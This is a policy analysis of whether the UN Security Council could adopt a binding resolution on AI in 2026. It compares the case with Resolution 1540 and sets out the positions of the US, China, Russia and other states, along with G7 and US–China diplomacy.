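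Britain's foreign secretary told the Council that AI's own founders were warning governments not to leave safety to them, and that governments had to listen. The speech, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), called for rigorous testing, government insight into what companies are doing and stronger defences against misuse. Britain also hopes for a single set of global principles and standards, and plans to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The foreign secretary did not ask for a resolution. Britain's AI Security Institute works closely with the American government, and Britain would gain little by provoking an American veto.

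Kratsios repeated the rejection he had made the previous year, saying that the United States opposed any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred word for AI. Kratsios said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate it for Americans and told other governments to "do the same for your people", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins.

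China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly. He called AI a shared asset for all humanity, promoted open-source development and said technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But China risks little by supporting UN oversight in general terms while the United States is sure to refuse it. Nobody has yet tested whether China would accept a binding duty on its own developers.

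### The November debate and Russia's text

Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired the open debate of 24 November 2026 on conflict resolution and rapid technological change, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026). The debate was much broader than frontier AI, and speakers spent much of their time on autonomous weapons, disinformation and peacekeeping.

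Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods of testing for risks and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Yeni Şafak reports that he also wanted direct lines between governments to prevent miscalculation. He called for a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but even that looks distant, since a push by around 100 countries to start negotiating one had fallen short in Geneva the week before.

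Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, wanted humans to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons and a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems. He also wanted developing countries to share in decisions about new technology, according to Anews. India's ambassador called the possible misuse of AI by terrorists and non-State actors "a matter of grave concern" and warned against letting technology deepen existing inequalities (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026)). In 2004, both countries objected to the Council making law for all states. A resolution modelled on 1540 would fit India's concern about terrorists, but much of what Pakistan wants concerns how states behave, which such a resolution would not cover.

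Russia submitted its own draft resolution on AI to the General Assembly. In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft says AI should not be the privilege of a few countries or companies, asks for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), a Chinese-language report from Russian state media. An Assembly resolution would not bind states, so the draft is useful mainly as a sign of Russia's position. It promotes access and leaves out controls, which fits Russia's objection to discussing information security in the 1540 Committee.

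The Council has taken some smaller steps. On 11 September 2026, 25 years after the attacks on New York and Washington, members were about to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Talks had reportedly been tense over its references to particular groups and new wording on technology (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). A presidential statement needs every member's agreement and is much weaker than a Chapter VII decision, so negotiating binding wording would presumably be harder. A new informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security, which could prepare a text but not adopt one, first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues.

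### The conditions of 2004

Resolution 1540 passed unanimously in favourable conditions. It came soon after a shock, and the five permanent members agreed. None of them wanted to protect the people it targeted, and it placed little burden on their industries.

The shock that preceded Resolution 1540 in 2004 was the exposure of the Khan network, which had killed nobody, although the memory of September 2001 made it more alarming. So a shock need not involve mass casualties to prompt a resolution. The Hugging Face intrusion and the Australian disclosure were alarming too. But while governments could all condemn a smuggling ring, a resolution prompted by these 2026 incidents would be about the conduct of a large American company that was cooperating with its own government.

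The permanent members agree far less on AI in 2026 than they did on Resolution 1540 in 2004. The United States led the drafting of that resolution but is now the firmest opponent of any global AI framework. At an Atlantic Council event in June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but he saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on some security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). Even if the United States changed its position, disagreements would remain, because France and Britain want oversight of developers, China wants an end to technology restrictions, and Russia's text focuses on access.

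Whether states can agree on a target depends on what the resolution covers. No government openly defends people who steal AI models or use them for crime. In early December 2026 Interpol's members adopted a resolution against the misuse of AI in crime and terrorism by 106 votes to one, according to The Standard's *Interpol warns AI fuels scams and terror as members back misuse resolution*. They encouraged police forces to share information and work with AI developers, which is much easier to accept than a duty to change the law. Many of Interpol's 196 members did not vote either way, but the result suggests that criminal misuse is the least controversial part of the subject. A resolution aimed at developers would be more divisive, because the United States and China each have companies to protect.

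In 2004, the burden of Resolution 1540 fell mostly on developing countries that had no export controls, because the permanent members already had the kind of laws and licensing offices it required. A resolution requiring registers, containment or limits on publishing AI models would fall mainly on a few companies in the United States and China, in an industry that both governments regard as vital. The companies, which have no vote on the Council, seem less opposed than their governments. Leading AI companies have promised governments more insight into their work, according to Britain's foreign secretary, and OpenAI has asked California for a stricter reporting law. But companies that welcome rules in general can still resist expensive ones.

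A narrow resolution against theft and criminal misuse would be much less burdensome and have a much more acceptable target, because developers already want to keep their weights from thieves and every permanent member can agree to punish criminals. It would also fit Kratsios's view that each country should legislate for its own people, since national parliaments would pass the laws. The remaining obstacle is that Washington would have to accept the principle of an international obligation on AI. It does accept one on weapons of mass destruction, and in 2025 it was defending the 1540 Committee's experts against Russia.

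### Evian, Shenzhen and the Global Dialogue

France also held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the leaders at Evian in June. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 members had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Any agreement the leaders reach on AI, at Evian or later, is only politically binding, but it could be a step towards a Council text, as the Kananaskis principles of 2002 were towards Resolution 1540.

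That comparison is imperfect because the 2002 summit included Russia, so four of the five permanent members had already accepted the principles when the Council took them up. The G7 now includes only three permanent members, and China has never belonged. The American president in 2002 also wanted stricter rules on weapons, while the current one opposes global rules on AI.

The US–China dialogue covers the two countries that matter most. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to it in Washington in September 2026, with a first meeting due by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents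 (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel would serve part of the purpose of an accident clause in a resolution without needing a Security Council vote, but smaller countries would depend on the US or China to pass warnings on.

The dialogue depends heavily on relations between the two governments. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were causing friction, and that analysts thought they might test the trade truce. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027.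 The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The dialogue between the United States and China matters to the Council mostly as preparation for a possible resolution. An understanding between them on how to test models could serve the same purpose as the permanent members' private talks before Resolution 1540. The two governments are now discussing practices and warnings, and neither has proposed making them legally binding on all states.

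In the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, by contrast, every UN member has a voice. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with the scientific panel. Its wide membership would answer the 2004 complaint that most states had too little say. Interest in AI is also wide. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI in the General Assembly's main debate of September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But the Dialogue cannot bind governments. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, also criticised it by name for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear".

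Guterres, the UN's most prominent supporter of the Dialogue, is also leaving when his term ends on 31 December 2026. After ten informal votes, the Council had not agreed on a successor, according to UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026). An acting Secretary-General would probably have less standing to press the large powers on AI.

### Whether a serious incident would change the votes

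Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of September 2001, is the best evidence that positions can change quickly. American policy on AI has also changed. The United States called a Council meeting on AI in December 2024 and nine months later rejected global AI governance outright, because a different administration was in office. The Trump administration is willing to act when it sees a security threat. In June 2026 it cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models with a single letter. If terrorists used a stolen model to kill many Americans, Washington might well want every country to outlaw holding such a model, and the Council would be the quickest way to get that.

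The Council can still agree on measures against armed groups, because a specific enemy makes agreement easier. On 30 November 2026 it unanimously renewed sanctions on the Somali group Al-Shabaab and let states inspect ships on the high seas if they reasonably suspect them of carrying banned supplies for the group (allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026)). The United States had failed to get a general power of this kind into Resolution 1540.

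Two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, Kratsios was as opposed to global rules as he had been a year earlier, which is a reason not to expect a change. Supporters of a resolution can reply that the intrusion did little damage, but a worse incident might divide the Council further. If an American model disrupted hospitals in China, China would demand controls on American developers and the United States would probably veto them. If a Chinese model disrupted American hospitals, China would be just as likely to veto controls on its own developers. Russia used its veto to protect Syria, its ally, even after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun.

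Rivalry also makes each side suspicious of rules it cannot check. A government that believes it is in a race will hesitate to slow its own companies based on a promise from the other side. Criminal laws against theft largely avoid this problem, since passing them would not slow either country's developers.

Who was responsible would therefore probably matter more than the number of victims. An attack by terrorists or a criminal gang could lead the Council to adopt a narrow binding resolution within weeks. After an accident at a leading developer, or an attack by a state, the permanent members would more likely argue over blame.

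A resolution adopted that quickly would have to use existing wording. The UN cybercrime convention could supply the computer-crime offences, but not a definition of a dangerous model or a duty on companies to protect one. Governments that want those provisions would need to agree on them before the incident.
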